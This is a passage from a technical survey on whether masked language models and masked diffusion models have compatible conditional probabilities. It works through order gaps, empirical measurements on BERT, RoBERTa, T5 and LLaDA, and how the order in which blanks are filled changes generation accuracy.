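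Majid and colleagues show that standard discriminative models, which learn to predict an output from an input without modelling how likely the input is, may violate the consistency conditions that a joint distribution requires. Their experiments indicate that models with common parameterizations (the formulas that turn weights into probabilities) may have difficulty learning the true conditionals. The experiments also support using the degree of violation as a proxy for how consistent a set of conditionals is.

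An example of our own shows how a formula can rule out compatibility. Suppose 10 percent of patients have flu. Cough, fever and aches each occur in 80 percent of patients with flu and 20 percent of those without, independently within each group. The model predicts each missing fact by logistic regression, which multiplies the odds by a fixed factor for each visible fact. It uses separate weights for every pattern of blanks and is trained with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

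If the flu status is visible, the model predicts a cough exactly: the odds are 4 with flu and 1/4 without. It can also predict flu exactly from fever and aches, because the odds are 1/144 with neither symptom and each symptom multiplies them by 16. But it cannot predict a cough from fever and aches if the flu status is blank:

| Other symptoms present | True chance of cough | Best logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
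| neither | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| one | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| both | 0.58 | 0.49 |

The first additional symptom multiplies the odds of a cough by about 1.4 and the second by about 4, because flu becomes likely only with two symptoms. Logistic regression has to use the same factor both times. For a patient with fever and aches, the chance of flu is 0.64 according to the model's other answers, which implies a cough probability of 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.58, but the model's direct answer is 0.49. This is the same type of contradiction as the one about the valve, and it occurs only because the formula is too simple.

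Large neural networks can represent these interactions, so their mismatch should be much smaller. Another option is to make compatibility automatic, as a left-to-right model does. Kim suggests that diffusion models could learn a score for whole texts and derive every conditional from it, but turning scores into probabilities requires a sum over all possible texts.

### Patterns that training rarely covers

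The loss weights each question by the share of training examples that contain it. A question that never appears in training has zero weight, so any answer to it is optimal. If training in the two-variable example never hides both variables, the model can learn all four one-blank answers perfectly and still put P(x1=1) at 0.5 instead of 0.6 when nothing is visible. Filling in x1 first then gives (1,1) a probability of 0.5 × 0.667 = 0.33, while filling in x2 first gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, assuming the other all-blank answer, P(x2=1) = 0.5, is correct. The order gap is −0.18.

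BERT's training hid about 15 percent of tokens, so it included almost no nearly blank texts. Masked diffusion models train on such texts, but only on a tiny fraction of the possible patterns, and they rely on generalization for the rest.

The small weights are only part of the problem, because texts with most of their words visible also give little information about some facts. *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* gives the example of a corpus of code and prose. Suppose half the texts are code, but a model's distribution puts the share at 80 percent. If the visible words give no clue to the type of text, the model's error in predicting the hidden part is 0.22 nats. If they make code 99.9 percent certain, the error falls to about 0.0006 nats, because the overall share of code then hardly affects the prediction. A training scheme that always leaves many words visible therefore gives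 almost no signal about the share.

This is mode blindness, which affects even coherent models. In an any-order model, the same weak signal also lets the predictions for nearly blank texts drift from what the model's other predictions imply. *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* also shows that if training hides the whole text in a fraction π of examples and scores the hidden part as a unit, the joint's KL divergence from the truth is at most the excess loss divided by π. With π at 1 percent and an excess loss of 0.001 nats, the divergence is at most 0.1 nats. *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative Masked Language Modeling* (2024) finds a related advantage, that hiding larger blocks makes better statistical use of the same data.

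### Unfinished training and miscalibration

Training also stops before the loss reaches its minimum. A network learns frequent and easy questions sooner than rare and hard ones, so at any stopping point its answers are at different distances from the truth. Unfinished training does not always mean more incoherence, though. A network that answers 0.5 to everything is perfectly compatible, because its answers fit a joint with four equal cells. The even-handed error from before shows what can happen in between:

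| Distance of each answer from the truth toward 0.5 | Odds ratio, x1 answers | Odds ratio, x2 answers | Log mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.38 | 1.40 | 0.013 |
| 50% | 2.27 | 2.33 | 0.028 |
| 20% | 3.93 | 4.03 | 0.025 |
| 0% | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The mismatch rises and then falls as the answers improve from the first row to the last, so a model that has learned nothing passes the test as easily as a perfect one.

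Miscalibration means that the probabilities are systematically too extreme or too cautious. *CONTESTS* points out that if two ways of computing the same probability disagree, at least one must be miscalibrated. Miscalibrated probabilities can still agree, though, and some forms of miscalibration do less damage than others. Text generators often have a temperature setting, which multiplies all log-probabilities by a constant and rescales them to sum to 1. If the constant is 0.8, the one-blank answers in our example become more cautious but remain compatible with each other, because they are exactly the conditionals of a joint whose cells are the original cells raised to the power 0.8 and rescaled. This holds for texts of any length. But the all-blank answers do not fit that joint, which puts P(x1=1) at 0.583, while applying the temperature directly to 0.6 gives 0.580. The order gap for (1,1)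 is about −0.02, even though the model was perfect before the temperature was applied.

### Whether scale should remove the problem

The proof of zero gap covers only the limit of a perfect model, but Kim's decomposition gives some reassurance about models close to that limit. If a model's error averages 0.01 nats per prediction along an order, its distribution over 128-token texts diverges from the truth by 1.28 nats. As the average error falls to zero along every order, all the orders converge on the true distribution, and the gaps on typical texts must vanish. Larger networks trained on more text usually have a lower loss, so we can reasonably expect their predictions to become more consistent.

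But the theory does not establish how fast this happens, and consistency need not improve at every step, as the table above shows. A low loss also does not guarantee small errors on patterns that training rarely covers. *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* considers data with separate modes, such as code and prose, and training that always leaves large parts of the text visible. The factor needed to convert excess loss into a bound on the joint's error then grows at least exponentially with the size of the visible part. More parameters would not change this, because the missing information depends on which conditionals the model is trained to predict. In *CONTESTS*, larger masked models were more consistent, but larger left-to-right models were less consistent when prompted to fill in blanks.

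Requiring exact compatibility is stricter than requiring small gaps, and there is no more reason to expect it from a larger network of the same design. Kim's paper leaves open how much each source of error contributes in a real network. It proposes tests on synthetic data that would vary which patterns of blanks training covers while holding the dependence between tokens fixed, but it reports no experiments.

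## Measurements on masked language models

Well before Kim's analysis, researchers were asking whether real masked models fit a joint distribution. In 2019 two of them mistakenly claimed that BERT defines a joint distribution over texts, and one later withdrew the claim. Others have since measured the mismatch between conditional probabilities directly and found it in every masked model they tested.

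### BERT as a random field

Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, argued that BERT is a Markov random field, which gives each text a probability proportional to the exponential of a score. To compute the score, they masked each token in turn and added up the logits (raw outputs) that BERT assigned to the correct tokens. They derived that the field's conditional distribution for any one token is BERT's prediction when only that token is masked. If that were right, all of these single-token predictions would be compatible, and Gibbs sampling with them would draw texts from the field.

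The sampling worked reasonably well. Annotators rated the fluency of 100 sentences from each model on a four-point scale, and BERT-base averaged 2.65, compared with 2.80 for OpenAI's GPT. But three colleagues at New York University found an error in the derivation, and Cho withdrew the claim in a blog post, *BERT has a Mouth and must Speak*.

Replacing "brown" with "white" in the text "brown cats" changes the network's score for the first position and also for the second, because the network now predicts "cats" from "white". The derivation wrongly treated the second score as a constant and cancelled it. Cho concluded that BERT gives a distribution for each token given the others, but that there may be no joint distribution consistent with all of them.

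Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings*, kept the score and changed the sampler. Computing the field's true conditional for one token would mean rescoring the text with every word in the vocabulary. Their method instead lets BERT propose a replacement token and then accepts the new text with probability

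min(1, [φ(new) × q(old | new)] / [φ(old) × q(new | old)])

where φ is the exponential of a text's score and q is the probability that BERT proposes one text from the other. The rejections correct for the difference between BERT's conditionals and the field's. The price is an extra pass through the network for every token in the text at each step. Goyal and colleagues found that the resulting samples were better than those from plain redrawing.

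Summing BERT's scores for each word given the others defines a random field, which is a joint distribution over the whole sentence, but the result depends on the choice of score. Goyal and colleagues tried logits and log-probabilities, which define two different fields, and neither field has BERT's conditionals. Torroba Hennigen and Kim prove that the log-probability field can have the wrong conditionals even when it is built from correct ones. In their example, two words can each be *a* or *b*, and the joint distribution gives (a, a) probability 0.97 and each other combination 0.01. If the second word is *b*, the first is *a* with probability 0.5. In the field built from these conditionals, that probability is 0.02.

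Sana and colleagues ran the original redrawing procedure on BERT for 10,000 steps per run and found that it often gets stuck. In 30 runs, they recorded 17 stretches in which the text barely changed. In the longest, the text stayed a string of 15 periods for 4,950 steps, because BERT gave each period a probability of at least 0.997 given the others. Another 50 runs started from sentences about health, sport, science, food or technology, and 46 of them passed at some point through text that a topic classifier scored as political at above its chance level. Sana and colleagues do not interpret this as movement toward politics, since the runs also leave the subject. Getting stuck does not prove incompatibility, because a sampler would also get stuck on a compatible joint distribution with a few sharp peaks. Proving incompatibility requires comparing the conditionals themselves.

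### Checking one answer against the others

Some researchers expected any mismatch to be negligible in models trained on large datasets. *On the Inconsistencies of Conditionals Learned by Masked Language Models*, an early draft by Tom Young and Yang You, tested this.

In T5 and its relatives, one blank can stand for several tokens, so the same network can compare two phrases in two ways. It can fill in only the second word, or it can fill in both:

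P(breast | chicken) / P(salad | chicken) = P(chicken breast) / P(chicken salad)

Compatible conditionals satisfy this exactly, because dividing both joint probabilities by P(chicken) leaves their ratio unchanged. T5-11B gave "chicken breast" a higher probability than "chicken salad" when only the second word was blank, but a lower one when both were. Young and You built 22,152 pairs like this from web text, using another masked model, BART, to supply the alternative words. Across six models, from T5-base to GLM-130B, the two sides of the equation differed by a median of 42 to 51 percent. In 6 to 9 percent of the pairs, the two methods ranked the phrases differently.

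BERT and RoBERTa do not give a joint probability for two blanks, but they can be tested with the odds-ratio condition. Two candidate words in each of two adjacent positions make four phrases and eight one-blank conditionals. Under the condition, any seven determine the eighth. Young and You collected 7,431 sets of four phrases, calculated one conditional from the other seven, and compared it with the one the model gave. The difference in log-probability was 0.836 for RoBERTa-base and 0.792 for RoBERTa-large.

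A gap of 0.8 means that the model's answer and the value implied by the other seven differ by a factor of about 2.2. If the model gives a word a probability of 0.3, the other answers imply either 0.67 or 0.13. If it gives 0.5, they may imply 1.1, which is not a valid probability. But the gap combines the errors in all eight answers. If these errors are independent and similar in size, a typical gap of 0.8 requires each log-probability to be off by only about 0.35, or a factor of 1.4.

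The size of the gap is the same whichever of the eight conditionals we solve for, and it equals the mismatch in the rectangle test that Sana and colleagues use. That allows a comparison between the two studies. Sana and colleagues drew 300 random rectangles per model from web passages, with replacement words from each model's own 50 likeliest predictions:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Average gap |
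|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 | 0.644 |
| BERT-large | 335 | 0.798 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 0.705 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 0.735 |
| ModernBERT-base | 150 | 0.753 |
| GPT-2 | 124 | 0.000 |

The two studies agree well, considering that they chose texts and candidate words differently. ModernBERT is a recent redesign of BERT, and its gap falls within the range of the older models. Sana and colleagues computed GPT-2's conditionals from its joint distribution, so the chain rule guarantees a gap of zero, and this result mainly checks the test rather than the model. They also found larger gaps where changing one word strongly affects the prediction of the other.

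Conditional probabilities are compatible at the optimum of the training objective, so Sana and colleagues go too far in describing the incompatibility as a structural consequence of that objective. The measurements show that real training stops short of that optimum, by a similar amount in models of different designs.

The later version of the study, by Young and colleagues, moved from word pairs to benchmark questions. It used ten placements of the blanks for each task on three benchmarks: Lambada, where the model predicts the last word of a passage; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions; and BIG-Bench, a mixed collection. The 14 percent disagreement for UL2-20B comes from MMLU and is an average over the placements. Whenever two placements give different answers to a question, at least one is wrong, so the disagreement alone implies an average error rate of at least 7 percent across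 the placements.

### Two orders for the same pair of words

*CONTESTS*, by Eitan Wagner, Yuli Slavutsky and Omri Abend, measures the order gap for pairs of adjacent words in real texts. Seven of the 18 models it tests are masked: two sizes of RoBERTa, two of its multilingual version XLM-RoBERTa, and three of the small masked network used to train ELECTRA. The other eleven are five sizes of Flan-T5 (a T5 trained to follow instructions) and six versions of Meta's Llama 2. The texts come from Wikipedia and from about 2,000 news articles published after the models' training data ended.

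For each model, Wagner and colleagues ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the gaps. The test ranks the gaps by absolute size and adds up the ranks, counting those of negative gaps as negative. If the gaps are symmetric around zero, the total should be close to zero. After correction for the number of tests, all 18 models failed on Wikipedia, and all but Flan-T5-xl and the smallest Llama 2 chat model failed on news.

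This test detects gaps whose center is off zero, but it is barely sensitive to their size. If half of a model's gaps are +2 and half are −2, the two orders disagree by a factor of about 7 on every pair of words, but the ranks cancel and the model passes. Passing therefore doesn't show that Flan-T5-xl is coherent. A model that fails may also be only slightly incoherent, because a gap of 0.01 on every pair is enough to fail given enough pairs, and RoBERTa's news sample had more than 85,000.

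The center and the spread of the gaps measure different things. A center away from zero means that one order fits the text better than the other, while the spread shows how much the two disagree on individual pairs. In the masked models, the medians were close to zero and the spread was wide. In the prompted left-to-right models and Flan-T5, the medians were further from zero and the spread was often narrower. The abstract of CONTESTS concludes that these models have the larger discrepancies. That is true of the center, but by spread the masked models are often worse. (The paper's discussion section says that the other models have larger variances as well, which doesn't match its description of the results.)

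Directional bias of this kind appears in models with no apparent goal, and its direction can change from one model to another. Taguchi scored the same four-sentence passages left to right and right to left with two masked models. He compared the score difference between directions for each passage's original sentence order with those for all 24 possible orders, on a 48-step scale whose midpoint means no preference. The original order fell 13 steps below the midpoint for one model and one step above it for the other.

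The gaps also depend on the text. Wagner and colleagues put 10,000 two-word noun phrases from fiction into a fixed template, producing sentences that were mostly grammatical but meaningless. On these sentences, the masked models' median gaps were notably further from zero than on real text, and the variance was higher. An inconsistency that would be unusual in a news article may therefore be ordinary in an odd sentence, and a baseline measured on one kind of text does not carry over to another.

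The model's uncertainty at each step, measured by entropy, predicts part of the variation. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many words. Real word pairs tended to get a higher probability when the model filled in the more predictable blank first. For example, RoBERTa-base had to fill in "authors James" in a news sentence about "co-first authors James Pai". The first name is hard to guess even when "authors" is visible, so it makes sense to fill it in last. Starting with the left word gave completions such as "president Ken", while starting with the right word gave several broken ones, such as "co-firsts to Pai".

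*Tractable Transformers for Flexible Conditional Generation* (2025) ran a broader comparison on SEDD, a diffusion model for text, and found that its likelihoods for 2,000 five-token sequences varied across all the possible orders.

According to *Tractable Transformers for Flexible Conditional Generation* (2025), this is why a model that generates good text from scratch can still be poor at filling in a partly written one.

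### Why left-to-right models fail the test

GPT-2 has a gap of exactly zero in one study, yet Llama 2, which also predicts text from left to right, fails in the other. The results differ because Sana and colleagues computed GPT-2's conditionals from the probabilities of whole texts, while Wagner and colleagues obtained Llama 2's by prompting it. The prompt tells the model that it will see a passage with one masked token, marked %, and possibly some corrupted tokens, marked @, and that it should reply with only the masked token.

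The prompt contains "% @" to get the probability of "brown" with the next word unknown, and "brown %" to get the probability of "cats" after "brown". Each answer is the probability that a certain reply follows a certain prompt, which is a valid next-token conditional of the model's joint distribution over strings. The four answers in an order gap follow four different prompts, and the chain rule for strings doesn't relate them. They would agree only if the model had learned the fill-in task accurately, and training can fall short there, as it does in a masked model.

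Misunderstanding the instructions could also produce gaps, so Wagner and colleagues checked how highly each model ranked the correct word. With one word blank, Flan-T5 and the basic Llama 2 models often ranked the correct word higher than the masked models did, so confusion about the task is unlikely to explain all of their inconsistency. The Llama 2 chat models ranked the correct words much lower, even though several of these models correctly ended their replies after one word.

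### The nearest joint distribution

The gaps show that no joint distribution fits. Torroba Hennigen and Kim used the Arnold-Gokhale method described earlier to measure how far the nearest one is from BERT's conditional probabilities. They hid two words in each of 1,000 sentences from SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs, and 1,000 from XSUM, a set of news summaries. They compared the nearest joint with three alternatives: BERT's own predictions with both words blank, the random field, and the joint rebuilt from a pivot using the Hammersley-Clifford-Besag theorem.

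The table gives the results for BERT-base on adjacent words. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

| Source of the probabilities | SNLI, both blank | SNLI, one blank | XSUM, both blank | XSUM, one blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's own answers | 74.7 | 13.8 | 39.3 | 4.9 |
| Random field | 126.1 | 18.4 | 47.6 | 5.5 |
| Rebuilt from a pivot | 589.0 | 17.7 | 174.3 | 6.5 |
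| Nearest joint | 21.6 | 13.3 | 8.4 | 5.3 |

BERT does badly when both words are masked because it predicts them as if they were independent. The pivot method is exact only when the conditional probabilities are compatible. Its perplexity of 589 shows how badly small inconsistencies can distort a joint distribution built from a few conditionals.

The nearest joint does much better because it uses all of the one-blank answers together. Its conditionals differ from BERT's by an average KL divergence of 0.018 nats on SNLI. This average gives equal weight to every word in the vocabulary as the visible neighbor, including thousands that make no sense in the sentence. When the neighbor is the word that actually occurs, the divergence is 0.181 nats, about 7 percent of BERT's total loss of about 2.6 nats per word. The method minimizes the first figure, so another joint might do better on the second.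 Both figures are broadly in line with the RoBERTa estimate above, because a typical error of 0.35 in log-probability corresponds to a divergence of about 0.06 nats.

One of their examples shows what a mismatch looks like in a sentence. In "The ___ ___ at the casino", BERT-base or BERT-large gives these one-blank answers:

- P(is | man) = 0.02 and P(was | man) = 0.33
- P(man | is) = 0.00002 and P(man | was) = 0.03

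After "man", "was" is about 16 times as likely as "is". But for all four predictions to come from one joint distribution, "is" would have to be about 90 times as likely as "was" overall in that position. This could happen if "is" were much more likely than "was" after nearly every other noun, but that seems implausible for English sentences about casinos. The random field multiplies the predictions together, which makes "man was" about 25,000 times as likely as "man is", the phrase in the original text.

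### Whether larger models are more consistent

The previous section reported the trend from the abstract of CONTESTS, that larger masked models are more consistent and larger prompted models less so. The paper's regressions do not establish this trend. The main regression predicts the variance of a model's gaps from its size, type and amount of training data. As the table is labeled, the effect of size in masked models is positive and significant, which contradicts the abstract. The coefficient for news is so large that a 70-billion-parameter model would have a variance of about 4,800, or typical gaps of about 70 nats, which is not credible for pairs of words. Most likely, the rows of the table are mislabeled.

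A second regression, in the appendix, treats each model family separately. The estimates for the three masked families suggest smaller variance in larger models, but none is statistically significant, and each family has only two or three models. Only Flan-T5 has a significant effect. Its coefficient is positive, meaning larger models have more variable gaps, although the paper's discussion calls the correlation negative.

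The other studies also give a mixed picture:

| Family and measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| T5, preferred phrase changes (Young and You) | 8.8% | 6.2% |
| RoBERTa, log-probability gap (Young and You) | 0.836 | 0.792 |
| RoBERTa, log-probability gap (Sana and colleagues) | 0.705 | 0.735 |
| BERT, log-probability gap (Sana and colleagues) | 0.644 | 0.798 |
| BERT, divergence from nearest joint, SNLI (Torroba Hennigen and Kim) | 0.181 | 0.173 |

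T5 offers the best evidence for improvement with size, because both of its measures fall steadily across four sizes from 220 million to 11 billion parameters. But this fifty-fold increase in size only lowers the median difference from 49 to 42 percent. The trend also doesn't hold across model families. UL2-20B and GLM-130B are larger than any T5, but their median differences are 50 and 51 percent. Young and You suggest that this is because these two models trained on longer blanks than the ones in the test. When they repeated the test with five-word phrases, however, the median differences rose to 78 and 72 percent. Longer phrases leave more room for errors to add up, so this result neither supports nor refutes their suggestion.

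### Pooling the conflicting answers

Combining a model's different answers to the same question may work better than relying on one. Young and You tried this on Lambada with a method they call Ensemble of Conditionals. It first hides only the last word of the passage and keeps the model's five or so most likely candidates. It then hides the last two words, the last three, and so on, each time recording each candidate's probability of being the final word. In a compatible model, a candidate's probability would be the same every time. The method picks the candidate with the highest single probability across all the versions.

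For UL2-20B and GLM-130B, combining answers from several versions of the blank gave a small but consistent gain in accuracy over the single-blank answer, and it improved on the best published Lambada results for open models at the time. Most of the gain came from the first few versions, and accuracy was best with about 10 to 20. Taking the highest probability worked much better than taking the average. Young and You suspect that a model's confidence in a word rises faster than the word's chance of being right, so that one very confident answer deserves more weight than several less confident ones. The method did not suit T5-11B because it requires longer blanks than those the model was trained on.

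Another repair, forcing the conditionals to be compatible, has less clear results. On SNLI, the conditionals of the nearest joint distribution predicted single words better than BERT's own, with perplexity falling from 13.8 to 13.3 for BERT-base and from 10.4 to 9.6 for BERT-large. Torroba Hennigen and Kim find this remarkable because BERT was trained specifically to make such predictions, and they suggest that training models to have compatible conditionals might improve them. On XSUM, the repair made single-word predictions slightly worse for both models.

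## Order effects in masked diffusion and other any-order models

BERT, RoBERTa and T5 fill a few gaps in an existing text, whereas a masked diffusion model generates the whole text, so a mismatch among its conditionals can change what it generates. On Sudoku, changing only the order in which a fixed network fills the blanks has raised its accuracy from 7 percent to more than 90 percent. Incompatible conditionals explain only part of such effects.

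### From random masking to random order

For each text used to train a masked diffusion model, the training program draws a masking rate t between 0 and 1, masks each token independently with probability t, and trains the network to predict the masked tokens. The usual scheme weights each prediction's loss by 1/t. To write a text, the trained network starts with every position masked and fills in one or more at a time, in an order set by a rule.

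Masked diffusion training doesn't specify a token order, but it amounts to training on all of them. Consider predicting token 1 of a three-token text when token 3 is visible and token 2 is masked. A model that fills in one token at a time makes this prediction only in the order 3-1-2, which is one of six possible orders. In diffusion training, where each token is masked with probability t, the chance that tokens 1 and 2 are masked and token 3 is visible is t²(1 − t). Multiplying by the weight 1/t and averaging over t from 0 to 1 also gives 1/6.

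The two figures are equal for every question in a text of any length. If the text has L tokens and m of them are blank, both figures are (m − 1)!(L − m)!/L!. The diffusion loss is therefore the average loss of a model that predicts one token at a time in a uniformly random order. Turok and colleagues trace such any-order models to work by Uria and colleagues in 2014, and credit the equivalence to Hoogeboom and colleagues in 2022 and Ou and colleagues in 2025, among others.

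### One network, many distributions

An unmasking policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing which blanks to fill next. Changing the policy can change the distribution that a network generates from, as noted earlier. Turok and colleagues give a formula for that distribution:

P(text) = sum over orders of (chance that the policy follows the order) × (product of the token probabilities along it)

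When both variables are blank, the two-variable model that illustrated the order gap gives the most likely value of x1 probability 0.5 and the most likely value of x2 probability 0.55. A rule that fills the most confident position first therefore starts with x2.

| Policy | (1,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Most confident first | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
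| Random order | 0.33 | 0.155 | 0.12 | 0.395 |

For a long text, the random-order probability is a sum over too many orders to compute, so researchers usually report a lower bound on its logarithm, the average log-probability over random orders. Under a deterministic rule for choosing the order, only one order can produce any given text. Turok and colleagues find that order by replaying the generation process and revealing the true token at each step, then add up the log-probabilities to get the text's exact log-probability.

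For LLaDA-8B, replacing the bound with the exact score under a most-confident-first rule lowered perplexity from 15.29 to 14.50 on Wikipedia text and from 85.17 to 78.91 on news. In smaller models of different sizes, left-to-right scoring lowered the loss by 0.05 to 0.07 nats per token. Because loss falls slowly as training computation grows, this cut the estimated computation needed to train a masked diffusion model from about 16 times that of a left-to-right model with equal loss to about 9 times.

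Turok and colleagues attribute the difference to a loose bound and to a random policy that large models don't use. Both explanations depend on incompatible conditionals, because if every order gave a text the same probability, the average over orders would equal the exact score under any rule that fills one token at a time. Apart from sampling noise in the bound, the difference is therefore an order gap. For LLaDA-8B, it is about 0.05 nats per token on Wikipedia text and 0.08 on news.

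A gap of this size can change answers on multiple-choice tests, where the program scores each option and picks the highest. Across six tasks, LLaDA-8B's average accuracy was 54.3 percent with the random-order bound, 56.8 percent with most-confident-first scoring and 58.5 percent with left-to-right scoring. On reading comprehension questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, the accuracies were 55.4, 60.2 and 65.1 percent, respectively.

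### What else makes the order matter

Most generation experiments measure the quality of the output, and several things besides incompatibility can make that depend on the order.

Filling several blanks at once can produce impossible text even when the order gap is zero. *CRoCoDiL* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, gives an example in which the only possible texts are "cat meows" and "dog barks", each with probability one half. With both words blank, a perfect network gives "cat" and "dog" equal probability, and likewise "meows" and "barks". Drawing both words at once therefore produces "cat barks" a quarter of the time and "dog meows" another quarter. Drawing them one at a time, in either order, produces only the two possible texts, each half the time.

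The size of this loss is the total correlation of the blanks that the program fills together:

total correlation = (sum of the entropies of the single tokens) − (entropy of the tokens taken together)

All the entropies are conditional on the visible text. In the example, each word has an entropy of log 2, and so does the pair, so the total correlation is log 2, or 0.69 nats. Kim proves that, for a perfect model, the total correlation equals the KL divergence between the true distribution and the distribution produced by filling all the blanks in one step.

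*Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing* proposes a sampler that limits the total-correlation loss. It provisionally fills half of the candidate blanks, checks how much the predictions for the other half change, and postpones the blanks whose predictions change too much. The paper reports up to 16 percent higher accuracy than other samplers on an instruction-following benchmark. The baselines include filling one blank at a time, which has no such loss, so part of that gain must come from a better order.

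Greedy decoding can also cause order effects. Many experiments always take the most likely token instead of sampling, and then even a model with compatible conditionals can produce different texts depending on the order in which it fills the tokens. Suppose the joint distribution is P(1,0) = 0.35, P(1,1) = 0.20, P(0,1) = 0.40 and P(0,0) = 0.05. Filling x1 first gives x1 = 1, with probability 0.55, and then x2 = 0. Filling x2 first gives x2 = 1, with probability 0.60, and then x1 = 0. The results are (1,0) and (0,1), although all the conditionals come from the same joint distribution.

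Yao analyses this effect by holding a text's total probability fixed. For example, two steps with probability 0.6 each have a product of 0.36, as do two steps with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4. A token with probability 0.6 must be the most likely one at its step, but when the right token has probability 0.4, another may be more likely. Under a simple model of the competing tokens, Yao proves that greedy decoding is most likely to recover a text when the probability is spread evenly over the steps.

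The remaining cause is that some orders require predictions that are harder to learn. In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Jaeyeon Kim (not the Kim who defined the order gap), Shah and colleagues (2025) study texts in which some tokens are random seeds and the rest are simple functions of the seeds. Computing the other tokens from the seeds is easy, but recovering the seeds from a scattered subset of the other tokens is a constraint puzzle. Assuming a conjecture from statistical physics, they prove that for certain functions and masking rates, random masking has a substantial chance of producing a puzzle that no efficient algorithm can solve. A model trained on one such family predicted the computed tokens well and the seeds badly.

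As the section on training explained, the order gap averaged over real text is the difference between the two orders' total estimation errors. If a model predicts real text better along one order than another, its conditionals therefore cannot fit one joint distribution. The conditionals can also be incompatible when the average errors are equal, because the two orders can still disagree about individual texts.

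### Accuracy under different orders

The largest effects are in Sudoku. Kim and colleagues raised a trained model's accuracy from under 7 percent with random order to almost 90 percent with an adaptive rule, without retraining. In *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion* (2026), Mohamud, Hasan and colleagues compared several rules on two small frozen networks, one for Sudoku and one for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part clauses. They also trained a tiny add-on network to choose positions where the main network's prediction was likely to be right.

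| Rule for the next position | Sudoku | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.3% | 87.2% |
| Highest probability | 18.7% | 86.9% |
| Largest lead over the second-likeliest token | 91.5% | 88.3% |
| Learned | 93.8% | 89.0% |
| Smallest error, judged from the solution | 100% | 93.9% |

A proper Sudoku has only one solution, so a perfect network would give the correct digit in every blank cell probability 1 and could fill the cells in any order, or all at once. The differences in the table therefore originate in estimation error. Other causes may add to them, since the network had 20 steps for a grid of 81 cells and probably filled several at once. Mohamud and colleagues also attribute order sensitivity to imperfections in the network.

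In *Scheduling Thoughts*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) revealed one position per step instead of filling several in parallel. They trained a separate network by reinforcement learning to choose the order and left the language model unchanged. The reward was the log-probability that the language model gave to the true tokens along the chosen order. For a model with a billion parameters, Sudoku accuracy rose from 82.0 percent with the best hand-written rule to 91.8 percent with the learned order. For LLaDA-8B, accuracy rose from 64 to 76 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only from 39.5 to 41 percent on the programming benchmark MBPP.

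If the conditionals were compatible, every order in this experiment would earn the same reward on a given text, and reinforcement learning would have nothing to improve. Xu and colleagues also found that an order designed by experts to follow a puzzle's logic can be worse than one fitted to the network.

For larger models, no single order is best in every case. *Pitfalls of Dependency-Ready Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Berrayana, Malon and colleagues, 2026) reports results for LLaDA-8B and the 7-billion-parameter Dream, both generating one token per step. Some of the results appear below as percentages. The Sudoku figures count correct cells, not solved puzzles.

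| Task | LLaDA, highest probability first | LLaDA, left to right | Dream, highest probability first | Dream, left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 63.8 | 77.0 | 80.6 | 81.1 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH500) | 27.2 | 37.0 | 37.2 | 41.6 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 39.0 | 37.8 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| Trip planning | 10.4 | 6.7 | 15.9 | 11.9 |
| Sudoku | 39.6 | 21.7 | 70.1 | 49.4 |

Generating left to right worked better for mathematics, where later steps use earlier results, and worse for Sudoku and trip planning. One GSM8K problem is to find the total cost of three pairs each of shorts at $16.50, pants at $22.50 and shoes at $42. With the highest-probability rule, the model filled in the subtotals before the numbers they depend on. It wrote 49 and 67 instead of 49.50 and 67.50, and got a total of 242. When it had to fill in the inputs before each result, the same model got the correct total,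 243.

The highest-probability figures in the table include a correction for a separate problem that hardly arises in left-to-right order. On a fixed-length canvas, confidence-based rules tend to fill the far end with end-of-text markers before writing the answer, which leaves too little room for it. The correction delays filling positions where the marker is the most likely token until it is the most likely token in every blank. Without the correction, Dream's GSM8K score under the highest-probability rule was 37.8 percent instead of 80.6, so an experiment that omits it can easily mistake this problem for an advantage of left-to-right order.

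These runs used greedy decoding for LLaDA and nearly greedy decoding for Dream, so their differences in accuracy probably reflect incompatibility in part but do not measure it.

Confidence-based rules often stay close to left-to-right order. Yao found rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.81 between left-to-right order and two such rules in the first block of text that LLaDA-2.1-mini generated, excluding end-of-text markers. On MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam benchmark, these rules scored 53.1 and 52.0 percent, against 54.8 for left to right and 19.6 for random order. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From Interface to Inference*, found that confidence-based rules in Dream and similar models mostly produced Python programs with the same structure as left-to-right generation. Their explanation is that a model may give a "return" statement a high total probability but spread it over many positions,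 so the next word looks more certain than a "return" at any one position.

### Scores for the same text

The cleanest way to isolate incompatibility is to score a fixed text in different orders, one token at a time. This involves no generation, so greedy choices, parallel filling and early end-of-text markers cannot affect the result. If the model's conditional probabilities come from a single joint distribution, the chain rule gives the text the same total log-probability in every order.

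Yao did this with LLaDA-2.1-mini and 1,000 web texts. Each text had a visible 32-token opening and a 128-token continuation to score, divided into four blocks. The test included left-to-right, right-to-left and random orders, plus three orders that use the true text to choose positions. The average log-probability per token was highest for the left-to-right order, at −3.00, and lowest, at −3.49, for an order that always revealed the least probable token first. Over 128 tokens, the 0.49-nat spread reported earlier adds up to about 63 nats, a factor of roughly 10^27 between two probabilities for the same text.

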